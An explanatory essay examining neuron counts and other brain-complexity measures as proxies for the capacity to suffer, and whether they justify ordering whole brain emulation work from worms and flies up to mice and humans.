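# Neuron count and brain complexity as measures of the capacity to suffer

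## Why brain size is used to order brain emulation work

People who compare the welfare of very different animals sometimes use neuron count, the number of nerve cells in a brain or nervous system, as a rough measure of how much each animal can suffer. By this measure, humans can suffer more than mice, and mice more than flies, which fits what most people already believe. Researchers in whole brain emulation, who try to copy the working of an entire brain into software, have started with worms, fish and flies, and hope to reach mice and eventually people. One argument for this order is that the first copies will have faults, that a faulty copy might suffer, and that a brain with fewer neurons can suffer less.

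### Maps, simulations and emulations

A neuron receives signals from other cells and passes signals on, in most animals by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Complete connectomes exist for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

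A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how each one behaves, so a working model also needs recordings from living brains. Even a model that behaves like the animal may do so through different internal causes. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an early roadmap for the field, therefore distinguished simulation from emulation. A simulation need only match a brain's outputs, while an emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the trace of that memory, or could report that there was none.

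This matters for welfare because an emulation deliberately copies the internal causes, which presumably include whatever happens in a brain when an animal suffers. The copy may still not feel anything. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" for a model with subjective experience and list it among their success criteria, but they don't examine it because the problem of consciousness is too complicated. A team could meet all the technical criteria they do examine and still not know whether its emulation can suffer.

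### Sentience, pain and moral weight

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses the word this way, according to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of his work. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A stubbed toe and a severe burn both have negative valence, but the burn's is more negative.

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by the nervous system, and it can happen without felt pain. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex through the spinal cord pulls the hand back before the person feels the burn. The worm *C. elegans* learns to avoid chemicals and temperatures it has encountered alongside harm. This learning requires nociception and some form of memory, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the worm feels pain.

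Comparisons between species use two more terms. A being's welfare range is the distance between the worst and the best it can feel at a moment, usually given as a fraction of the human range. Its moral weight is how much its welfare counts in a decision, relative to a human's. Nobody can measure either one directly, so people look for a proxy, something they can measure instead. Neuron count is the obvious candidate, but it may be a poor one.

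### The usual sequence of organisms

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, give these figures for the five organisms they cover:

| Organism | Neurons | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days old | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
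| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

The fish larva has over 300 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse has 500 times as many as the fly, and the human has about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. No plausible correction to the counts would reverse these gaps. The order of the fish larva and the fly, however, depends on how brain size is measured. The fly has less than 50% more neurons than the fish larva, but the fish larva's brain is larger by volume.

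The neuron counts in the table are also not directly comparable. The worm's 300 neurons are spread over its whole body, with only about half of them in the head, and its listed volume is that of the whole animal. The fish is a larva. An adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons, a hundred times as many as the larva, which would put it much nearer the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues also name bees, ants and rats among the relevant animals they did not cover.

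Sandberg and Bostrom proposed the order before these figures were published. They suggested starting with an animal that has a fixed set of neurons, such as the worm *C. elegans*, then moving to an invertebrate such as a snail or an insect, a small mammal, a large mammal and finally a human. Work has gone furthest on the smallest brains. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle, where one of the 2025 report's authors works, described basic models that include nearly all the neurons of the worm and the fly. It reported scientists' estimates that full emulations would take three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fruit fly, and likely a few decades for a human.

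### The practical reason

Small nervous systems are cheaper to map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The total is about $5 million for the worm and $10 million for the fish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and it could well cost more because mammalian neurons are large, have complicated shapes and need more human checking.

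The amount of data also grows with brain size. Images of a whole worm at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 4 to 12 terabytes, and images of a mouse brain about a million terabytes. Larger living brains are also harder to record from. Researchers have captured the activity of about half the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of the larval fish's brain, but only around 1 percent of the neurons in a mouse. A worm model runs on an ordinary computer.

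Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose what they call a "detail-first" strategy. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. It may have to include the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once, the glial cells that surround neurons, or direct electrical junctions between cells. In a worm, a fish larva or a fly, researchers can realistically hope to measure nearly everything, build the model, and find out which details make a difference. They can then approach the mouse knowing what to look for, and with a success to show to funders. Collins (2018) had made a similar argument in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, saying that a working virtual insect would show that emulation is possible and make emulating larger brains seem less fanciful.

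These practical reasons are good, but they do not depend on whether animals can feel anything. Zanichelli and colleagues say in their preface that they do not examine ethics or consciousness. The practical reasons also favour the animals that are easiest to study, which are often small but not always those with the fewest neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the worm's neurons are so small that their electrical behaviour is hard to study, and they allowed that the first emulated organism might be more complex. The zebrafish larva is a candidate largely because it is transparent.

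### The welfare reason

It is harder to find an author who gives the welfare reason. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop that deliberately avoided ethics, and their milestones are tests of technique. A mouse emulation, for instance, would show that the approach can handle mammalian anatomy. They list an "investigation of safety concerns" under large mammals but don't say whose safety they mean.

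*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat them. Press coverage of the paper contains most of a welfare argument, spread across different articles. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg remembers switching off an office computer and realising that this deleted a neural network. The network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria underfoot, but Sandberg ties moral concern to complexity, saying that "a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about". Sandberg also warned that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged human emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes Sandberg imagining a large number of such "patients", with no realistic chance of a cure and no permission to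 switch them off. Both warnings are reasons to make early mistakes on something other than a human, but they don't show that it is safe to make them on a worm or a fly.

The closest thing to an explicit reason for ordering the work by brain size comes from a journalist. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, an emulated worm or insect would cause "little worry about the software's legal and moral status", and the real question arises with mammals. The article bases this on laboratory rules, which place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates. Those rules don't establish whether invertebrates can suffer, and if they are wrong about insects, an emulation policy based on them will be wrong in the same way.

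Collins gives a different ethical reason for starting with insects. An accurate insect emulation may well be conscious in some form, so it offers "an early opportunity to develop ethical guidelines" before anyone emulates a human. This reason doesn't depend on insects suffering less than people do, although if they suffer a great deal, practicing on them would do serious harm.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, summarises the case that the philosophers Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl have made against building conscious machines. They argue that engineers may create suffering by mistake and never stop it, because they can't tell when a system has become conscious. Metzinger favours a ban, while Basl favours milder precautions. Starting with small brains could count as a precaution, but only if we also assume that smaller brains would suffer less.

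So the welfare reason is mostly implied. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. The first emulations of any brain will be faulty.
2. A faulty emulation may suffer without its makers noticing.
3. If some being has to bear that risk, it should be the one least able to suffer.
4. Beings with fewer neurons are less able to suffer.
5. Therefore the first emulations should be of the smallest brains.

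The first premise is close to certain, and the detail-first strategy makes it more so. To learn whether a detail matters, researchers have to run models that lack it, so the strategy requires a long series of deficient emulations of worms, fish and flies. The second premise depends on whether software can be sentient at all. The third is hard to dispute for a single run, but a small emulation takes little computing power to repeat, and a thousand runs of a fly might add up to more suffering than one run of a mouse. Only the fourth premise, which usually goes unstated, turns a general caution into an order in which to emulate species.

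### Two claims inside one assumption

The welfare reason tends to mix two claims about what "less able to suffer" means. One is that a being with fewer neurons is less likely to be sentient, and the other is that if it is sentient, it suffers less.

Either could be true without the other. Perhaps flies are much less likely than mice to feel anything, but a fly that does feel can be in agony. Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant* raises the possibility that an experience that activates just a few pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. Or perhaps flies are as likely as mice to be sentient but feel everything faintly.

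A rough calculation shows why the claim about whether an animal is sentient should be kept separate from the claim about how much it can suffer. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a fly is sentient. If a sentient fly has the same welfare range as a human, its expected welfare range is a tenth of a human's. If welfare range is instead proportional to neuron count, the fly's expected range is about one six-millionth of a human's. The chance of sentience is the same in both cases, so the 
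difference comes entirely from the claim about amount.

Behaviour and anatomy can provide evidence about whether an animal is sentient, but estimating how much it feels requires some link between the physical size of its brain and the strength or quantity of its experience, which is much harder to find.

Someone who has to order emulation work by welfare therefore has several jobs to do:

1. Count the neurons, state whether the figure covers the brain or the whole nervous system, and decide whether a count is the right measure of complexity in the first place.
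2. Choose a rule that turns the count into a welfare range or a moral weight.
3. Test that rule, by asking whether more neurons make a pain more intense and whether a larger brain holds more experience.
4. Score each animal on the evidence that it is sentient, for example with the eight criteria that Birch and colleagues set out in 2021.
5. Combine the probability of sentience with the amount of suffering.
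6. Decide how much of the animal's score carries over to a software copy of its brain, which may be incomplete or damaged.
7. Set the resulting order beside the order by neuron count, and find out which animals have moved and which step moved them.

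## Counting neurons and choosing a measure of brain complexity

Researchers estimate the number of neurons in a human brain by counting a sample and multiplying, since nobody has counted them all. Each method of doing this has its own errors, which are large enough to change how animals with similarly sized brains rank by neuron count.

### How researchers count

Most counts for mammals and birds come from the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns brain tissue into a liquid and counts the cell nuclei in it. *The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes the steps. A technician hardens the tissue in a formaldehyde solution for two weeks or more, cuts it up and grinds the pieces in detergent, which dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. The technician stains the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, shakes the liquid until they are evenly spread,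 and counts the nuclei in four tiny samples. If the samples average 60 nuclei per 0.0001 millilitres, and there are 50 millilitres of liquid, the tissue contained 30 million cells. The technician then uses an antibody that binds to a protein in the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells were neurons. If that share is 60 percent, the tissue had 18 million neurons.

The method assumes that every brain cell has exactly one nucleus. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* reports that the antibody misses a few types of neuron, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, and that grinding can lower the count by breaking nuclei. These errors are modest. Herculano-Houzel reports that estimates vary by less than 10 percent between samples of the same structure.

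A bigger problem is that researchers have dissolved so few human brains to count their neurons. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from four men. Their counts had a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, from which Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the true average. Another team used the same method on the brains of five older women and got a mean of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found that sex, age and brain weight did not clearly explain the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure and stresses how difficult post-mortem research on human brains is. By either figure, a human has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse.

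Stereology, an older method, counts cells in thin slices and multiplies their density by the volume of the structure. In a small patch of tissue, it gives results similar to those from dissolving the tissue. According to *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, neurons made up 65 percent of the cells in chimpanzee visual cortex when researchers dissolved it, and 72 percent by stereology. For the minke whale, the two methods differ fourfold. Stereologists had estimated 12.8 billion neurons in its cortex. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dissolved half of one brain, doubled the result and got 3.2 billion. They suspect that the earlier team sampled too little of a very large cortex. That is plausible, but several of them have long argued that the number of cortical neurons explains human intelligence,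 and a whale with nearly as many as a human would count against that idea.

Researchers can use a connectome to count individual neurons, but usually in a single animal and only in the tissue they imaged. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, list 139,255 neurons in the brain of a female fruit fly. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analyses an earlier release of the same map, which had 127,978 neurons because its visual areas were unfinished. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, count 166,691 in a male, but that total includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Another map of brain and cord, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), lacks about 9,390 neurons because the imaged tissue did not include a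 layer just behind the eyes.

Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, dissolved fly brains and counted 199,380 neurons, 43 percent more than in the connectome of the female brain. Counts from single brains varied by about 25 percent because the brains are so small, so Raji and Potter pooled three at a time, which cut the variation to 8 percent. Their final figure has a standard error of only 3,400, so chance can't explain the 60,000 extra neurons. Either one of the methods is very inaccurate or they are not counting the same cells.

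When nobody has counted a species' neurons, people estimate the number from brain mass. But the curve relating neuron number to brain mass differs between groups of animals. For the minke whale, the curve for non-primate mammals predicted 38.7 billion neurons, a third fewer than the 57.5 billion that Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues counted, though their count was within the curve's 95 percent prediction interval. The primate curve would predict about 140 billion for a brain of the same mass.

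Neuron estimates are least reliable for farmed fish. They usually start from counts in fish weighing less than four grams, such as the guppy and the zebrafish. One online calculator used the zebrafish's 10 million neurons for a 3-kilogram salmon, which weighs about 4,000 times as much. *Moral Weights of Animals* (Bruns and Davies, 2022) used brain mass and a range of neuron densities to estimate 8 to 64 million for the salmon, so its low estimate is below the zebrafish's count. A curve that the group Invincible Wellbeing fitted to the body masses of 131 species gives 1.9 billion, 27 times as many as a mouse has. But most of the larger animals used to fit that curve are birds and mammals, whose brains are roughly 15 times as big as those of fish of the same weight. Dividing by 15 reduces the salmon estimate to about 130 million.

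### Brain mass, body size and intelligence

Even a perfect count would leave open whether neurons are the right thing to count. Brain mass is easier to measure, but neurons differ in size, so brains of the same mass can contain different numbers of them. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) estimates that neurons in the elephant's cortex, including their branches, are 10 to 40 times as large as those in other mammals. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* found that dogs have more cortical neurons than lions or brown bears, whose cortices are up to three times as large.

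Large bodies also need more neurons for basic sensing and movement. Dividing brain mass by body mass corrects for this too strongly and ranks shrews above humans. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, instead divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its size. In one common version, the expected mass in grams is 0.12 times the body mass in grams raised to the power of two thirds. A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams, so a 1,350-gram brain gives an EQ of 7. A 5-tonne elephant with a 4.6-kilogram brain has an EQ of 1.3, about the same as a squirrel. *Aging*, a review of research on elephants, puts their EQ at about 2.0, so the result depends on which curve and body masses are used. EQ would also be a strange measure of the capacity to suffer, since getting fatter lowers an animal's EQ without changing its brain.

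Researchers mostly judge these measures by how well they predict intelligence. Whether intelligence adds moral weight is a separate question. EQ predicts intelligence poorly. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have higher EQs than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014) tested 36 species on tasks such as reaching around a transparent cylinder to get food instead of bumping into it, and found that absolute brain volume best predicted their scores. But in a later study, ravens, whose brains weigh only 14 grams, did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task.

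Ravens may manage this because birds pack their neurons densely. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. That is slightly more than a macaque monkey has in its cortex, although the macaque's brain weighs four times as much.

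Neuron number therefore predicts intelligence better than size does, at least among mammals and birds. Insects fit the pattern less well. In *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, Chittka and Niven (2009) compared a list of 59 honeybee behaviours with a list of 22 moose behaviours. The comparison is rough because biologists don't compile such lists in a uniform way. Chittka and Niven also pointed to computer models in which 12 neurons perform a simple visual categorisation and a few hundred perform basic counting, so an ability that looks sophisticated may need very few neurons.

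### The cerebellum problem

The African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brain of one adult male and counted 257 billion, but 251 billion of these were in the cerebellum, a densely packed region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in the human cortex. An elephant would therefore count as three humans if we weighted animals by whole-brain neurons, but as a third of a human if we used cortical neurons.

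Mammals usually have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the minke whale has 18 and the elephant has 45. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that the elephant's ratio may be partly due to its trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle and can pick up vibrations. It's hard to see why controlling a trunk should make an animal suffer more.

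The human cerebellum also has most of our neurons, 69 billion of 86 billion, or 80 percent. The cortex has 16.3 billion and the rest of the brain has 0.7 billion. A few people are born without a cerebellum, yet they are conscious. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a woman of 24 who had trouble walking steadily and mild mental impairment, but who was plainly aware of her surroundings. So consciousness doesn't require those 69 billion neurons. The cerebellum may still add to the strength of feeling in people who have one, and the woman's brain may have adapted as she grew up.

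Counting only the cortex has problems too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that put the average human cortex at about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, with roughly twofold differences between individuals. Flies have no cortex, so this measure gives them zero. One could instead count only the fly's central brain, leaving out the visual areas. Of the 118,501 neurons that lie wholly within the fly's brain, 77,536 are in visual areas and 32,388 stay within the central brain. To choose between these figures, we would need to know which neurons contribute to feeling.

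The table ranks seven species by four measures, with approximate values in brackets. The elephant and whale figures come from the two studies above that dissolved brain tissue, and the bird figures come mostly from Olkowicz and colleagues. The second column uses typical adult body weights.

| Species | Brain mass | Brain as share of body mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
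|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 (1.5 kg) | 2 (2%) | 2 (86 billion) | 1 (16 billion) |
| African elephant | 1 (4.6 kg) | 6 (0.09%) | 1 (257 billion) | 2 (5.6 billion) |
| Minke whale | 2 (2.7 kg) | 7 (0.04%) | 3 (57 billion) | 3 (3.2 billion) |
| Raven | 4 (14 g) | 4 (1.2%) | 4 (2.2 billion) | 4 (1.2 billion) |
| Chicken | 5 (3 g) | 5 (0.2%) | 5 (220 million) | 5 (60 million) |
| Mouse | 6 (0.4 g) | 3 (1.7%) | 6 (70 million) | 6 (14 million) |
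| Fruit fly | 7 (0.04 mg) | 1 (3–4%) | 7 (140,000) | 7 (no cortex) |

Humans rank first only in number of cortical neurons. The raven, chicken, mouse and fly keep the same order on every measure except brain mass relative to body mass, on which the fly ranks first. Someone deciding whether to emulate a fly or a mouse would therefore get the same ranking from brain mass, total neurons or cortical neurons. The choice among these measures matters a great deal for whales and elephants, but nobody plans to emulate them soon.

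### Synapses and information-processing capacity

Counting synapses instead of neurons barely changes the gap between humans and flies. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, according to Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025), and Dorkenwald and colleagues detected about 130 million in the fly. A human therefore has almost 800,000 times as many synapses as a fly and about 600,000 times as many neurons.

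Synapse counts are also less certain. Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach only 45 percent of the receiving ends to an identified neuron, which left 54.5 million synapses between identified pairs. Their map omits electrical synapses because the images were not sharp enough to show them. A sending site in a fly usually contacts several receiving sites, and each contact counts as a separate synapse.

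Another option is information-processing capacity, the amount of information a brain can handle per unit of time. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shriver assumes that the best metric would be the capacity of the brain systems that matter morally, and treats neuron counts as a rough approximation of it. Shriver draws on the neuroscientists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who argue that capacity depends on the number of neurons and synapses, the distance between neurons, and how fast signals travel along neurons and across synapses.

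Large brains are at a disadvantage because their neurons are farther apart. A milligram of cortical grey matter contains about 122,000 neurons in a mouse, 21,000 in a human and 3,700 in an elephant. If the neurons were evenly spaced, neighbours in the elephant's cortex would be 1.8 times as far apart as in a human's and 3.2 times as far apart as in a mouse's. Chittka and Niven add that energy limits how often neurons can fire. Small brains use more energy per gram, so they can sustain more spikes in the same amount of tissue.

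Shriver concludes that a much smaller brain could have more capacity than a larger one. That could well be true of some animals with similar neuron counts. It's much less likely for a fly and a mouse, because each fly neuron would need to process 500 times as much information as a mouse neuron, and none of the differences above is nearly that large. Nobody has measured the capacity of a whole brain, so capacity is more useful for correcting a neuron count than for replacing it.

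Counting spikes would not solve the problem either. A spike is all-or-nothing, but some invertebrates rely more on neurons whose voltage rises and falls smoothly and which release more or less of their chemical signal accordingly. Most neurons in the worm *C. elegans* work this way, as do many in the visual system of flies. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Laughlin (1996) found that graded signals in certain visual neurons of the blowfly carry more than 1,500 bits per second, several times the highest rates then known for spiking neurons.

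A single fly neuron may even function like many neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues describe a visual neuron, CT1, that sends signals to 6,399 other neurons, and note that parts of some large fly neurons operate somewhat independently. They suggest that these parts, rather than whole cells, might be the right units. If so, the neuron count understates the complexity of the fly's brain, though nobody knows by how much.

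### Integrated information and perturbational complexity

The measures so far would give the same result if a brain's parts were disconnected, or at best would reflect only the number of connections. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, consciousness depends on how the parts are connected. To calculate the theory's measure, phi, you work out how much you can infer about a network's past and future states from its current state. Then you divide the network into two parts, replace the signals between them with random noise, and see how much of that information is lost. You repeat this for every possible division, and phi is roughly the smallest loss.

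If a network can be divided in two without losing anything, it is two separate systems and its phi is zero. Phi is also zero for a network in which signals only flow forward, however many neurons it has. According to the theory, the cerebellum's billions of neurons add little to phi because its circuits run largely in parallel, with little exchange between them.

Nobody can calculate phi for a real brain because there are too many ways to divide it. A network of *n* neurons can be divided in two in 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways, which for the worm's 300 neurons is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila melanogaster* (Leung et al., 2021) reports that integrated information, calculated for small groups of recording channels in fly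 brains, fell under anaesthesia. This means an awake fly's brain is more integrated than an anaesthetised one, but we could conclude that the awake fly feels something only if integrated information theory were true.

Many researchers doubt that phi measures consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large grid of simple logic gates could have a higher phi than a human brain while doing nothing we would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid could be conscious. People who find this absurd have a good reason to reject phi as a measure of consciousness. Even if Tononi's theory is right, phi measures how much consciousness there is, not how bad an experience feels.

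The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, is a practical test inspired by the same idea. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior*, stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse and recorded the brain's electrical response through electrodes on the scalp. They converted the response into a grid of ones and zeros showing which areas were active at each moment, and measured how far a computer could compress it. If the pulse affects only one spot, or if every area responds identically, the grid compresses well and the score is low. The score is high when the response is widespread and varied.

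Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. Some were awake or dreaming, and others were in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. A cutoff of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states perfectly, although the team had chosen it using these same people. A better test came from 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show limited but definite signs of awareness. Of these, 36 scored above the cutoff, as did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state. Those nine may be conscious without being able to show it, or the index may be wrong about them.

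PCI is better tested than phi, but only in humans. Researchers have adapted it for rats and mice, using electrodes inside the brain, and a version for flies might be possible. That version could show whether an awake fly's brain responds in a more complex way than an anaesthetised one's. But the cutoff of 0.31 depends on people's reports of what they experienced, and flies can't give any. A higher score also doesn't mean stronger pain. Someone enjoying a meal and someone with a toothache would both be well above the cutoff.

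### Why a fly's wiring can matter more than its neuron count

A connectome can't show whether a fly is sentient either, but it does show how neurons are connected, which a neuron count leaves out. Fewer than 5 percent of the neurons in a male fly's brain are specific to males or differ in form from a female's, but 12 percent are wired differently, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Two brains with nearly the same number of neurons can therefore work quite differently.

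Wiring also shows how much a nervous system integrates information, which matters on theories that tie consciousness to integration. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculated that about three quarters of all neurons in an adult fly have their connections entirely within the brain, compared with a quarter to a third in a fly larva and 8 to 15 percent in the worm. A network has a phi (a measure of integrated information) of zero if signals travel through it only one way. This doesn't apply to the adult fly's brain, because half of the neurons in its visual areas receive signals back from the central brain.

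On the other hand, much of the fly's behaviour may not need the central brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* traced the routes from sensory neurons to the neurons that control muscles, glands and organs. The strongest influences were mostly local. For instance, a leg's sensors have most effect on that leg's muscles. Longer connections coordinate these local loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them but aren't essential for action. The researchers estimated these influences from the wiring, and they say that such estimates can't replace experiments. If they are right about the influences, a fly pulling its leg away from something harmful is weak evidence that its brain registered pain, whether it has 140,000 neurons or 200,000.

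## Turning a neuron count into a moral weight

A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but to work out how many flies matter as much as one mouse, we also need a rule that converts neuron counts into moral weights. The simplest rule makes weight proportional to neurons, so an animal with a thousandth of our neurons has a thousandth of our moral weight. Other rules, applied to the same counts, give a fly anything from the full weight of a human to less than a billionth of it.

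### Who has proposed weighting by neurons

Everyone who has proposed the method offers it as a rough proxy, and most of them want to compare whole populations of animals.

Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals*, want governments to include animals when weighing the costs and benefits of a policy. Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues note in a later paper that policymakers often leave animals out, partly because they have no common scale for humans and other species. Economists already use consumption as an imperfect measure of how well off people are, and Budolfson and Spears suggest using some physical property of animals, such as neuron count, in the same way. They call neuron count "overly simplistic" but think it may be good enough for a global analysis that sorts billions of animals into a few groups, such as mammals and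 insects. For a particular species, they would want experts to build a better measure, perhaps from cortex-like neurons, stress hormones and social behaviour.

The philosopher William MacAskill also weighs animals by neuron count in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. A draft that Shriver quotes calls weighing by neurons a "very rough heuristic" and leaves open whether it gives humans too much weight or too little. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, MacAskill calculated that humans outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by 30 to 1, but that wild fish outweigh humans by 17 to 1. When *Is improving the welfare of arthropods and nematodes* extends MacAskill's table to nematode worms and to arthropods, the group that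 includes insects and crustaceans, these animals outweigh all the others.

For *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people how many of each animal had the same moral value as one human. The median answers were 500 chickens, 50 cows and 35 pigs, while the ratios of human to animal cortical neurons are roughly 320, 53 and 38. The match was poor for lobsters, for which people said 4,000 and the neuron ratio was 160,000.

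Alexander partly retracted the post after a reader surveyed 263 other people and got medians of 25 chickens, 3 cows and 5 pigs. Rethink Priorities' *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* traced the difference to people who wouldn't name a number. In its own survey of 526 people, the median for cows was 50 when it took refusals to mean that no number of cows would be enough, and 6 when it excluded them. The answers also varied enormously, with many people valuing an animal as much as a human and many others saying that no number of animals could equal one. In *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number*, Alexander accepted that it was unclear how much to conclude from this. Even a good match between survey answers and neuron counts would not have proved much because, as Shriver points out, cuteness also ranks chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens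 and chickens above shrimp.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about animal welfare for effective altruists, has made the widest-ranging estimates. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025) covers 15 groups, from cattle to soil worms. Grilo expects that things besides neurons affect how much an animal can feel, but prefers a simple formula because it can also cover animals that nobody has studied. Some of the inputs are very rough, such as the neuron counts for soil mites, springtails and nematodes, which a chatbot guessed.

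### Ten humans or 5,000 chickens

Shriver illustrates linear weighting with a choice between raising the welfare of 10 humans or 5,000 chickens by two points each on a ten-point scale. A human has 86 billion neurons and a chicken 220 million, so one human counts as much as about 390 chickens. The humans gain 10 × 2 = 20 points. The chickens gain 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 points, or about 25.6 human points after dividing by 390, so this weighting favours helping the chickens. Shriver's report gives the chickens only 12.82 points and favours the humans, apparently because the calculation left out the two points per chicken.

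The result is close, so small changes matter. With 3,500 chickens, the chickens would gain 18 points and the humans would win. If we counted only neurons in the cortex or pallium, the original 5,000 chickens would gain about 37 points. Dropping the assumption that moral weight is proportional to neuron count would change the result much more.

### The general formula

Budolfson and Spears and Grilo both use a power law:

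weight = (*N* / *H*)^*a*

Here *N* is the animal's neuron count, *H* is the human count, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly weight falls as brains get smaller. A human always has a weight of 1. The table gives weights for the chicken and four animals that matter to emulation research. It uses the commonly cited figure of 960,000 neurons for the honeybee.

| Animal | Neurons | Weight at *a* = 1 | Weight at *a* = 0.5 | Weight at *a* = 0 |
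|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 1/290,000,000 | 1/17,000 | 1 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1/610,000 | 1/780 | 1 |
| Honeybee | 960,000 | 1/90,000 | 1/300 | 1 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1/1,200 | 1/35 | 1 |
| Chicken | 220 million | 1/390 | 1/20 | 1 |

The animals stay in the same order for any exponent above zero, so a team that runs one emulation of each animal would get the same ranking from *a* = 0.1 as from *a* = 2. The exponent matters when the number of animals or runs differs, such as when comparing 10 humans with 5,000 chickens, or one run of a mouse emulation with a thousand runs of a fly emulation.

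An exponent of 1 gives linear weighting. This fits the view that each neuron, or each small circuit, adds its own bit of feeling regardless of what the rest of the brain is doing. On that view, a brain with ten times as many neurons contains ten times as much feeling, much as ten people with headaches have ten times as much pain as one.

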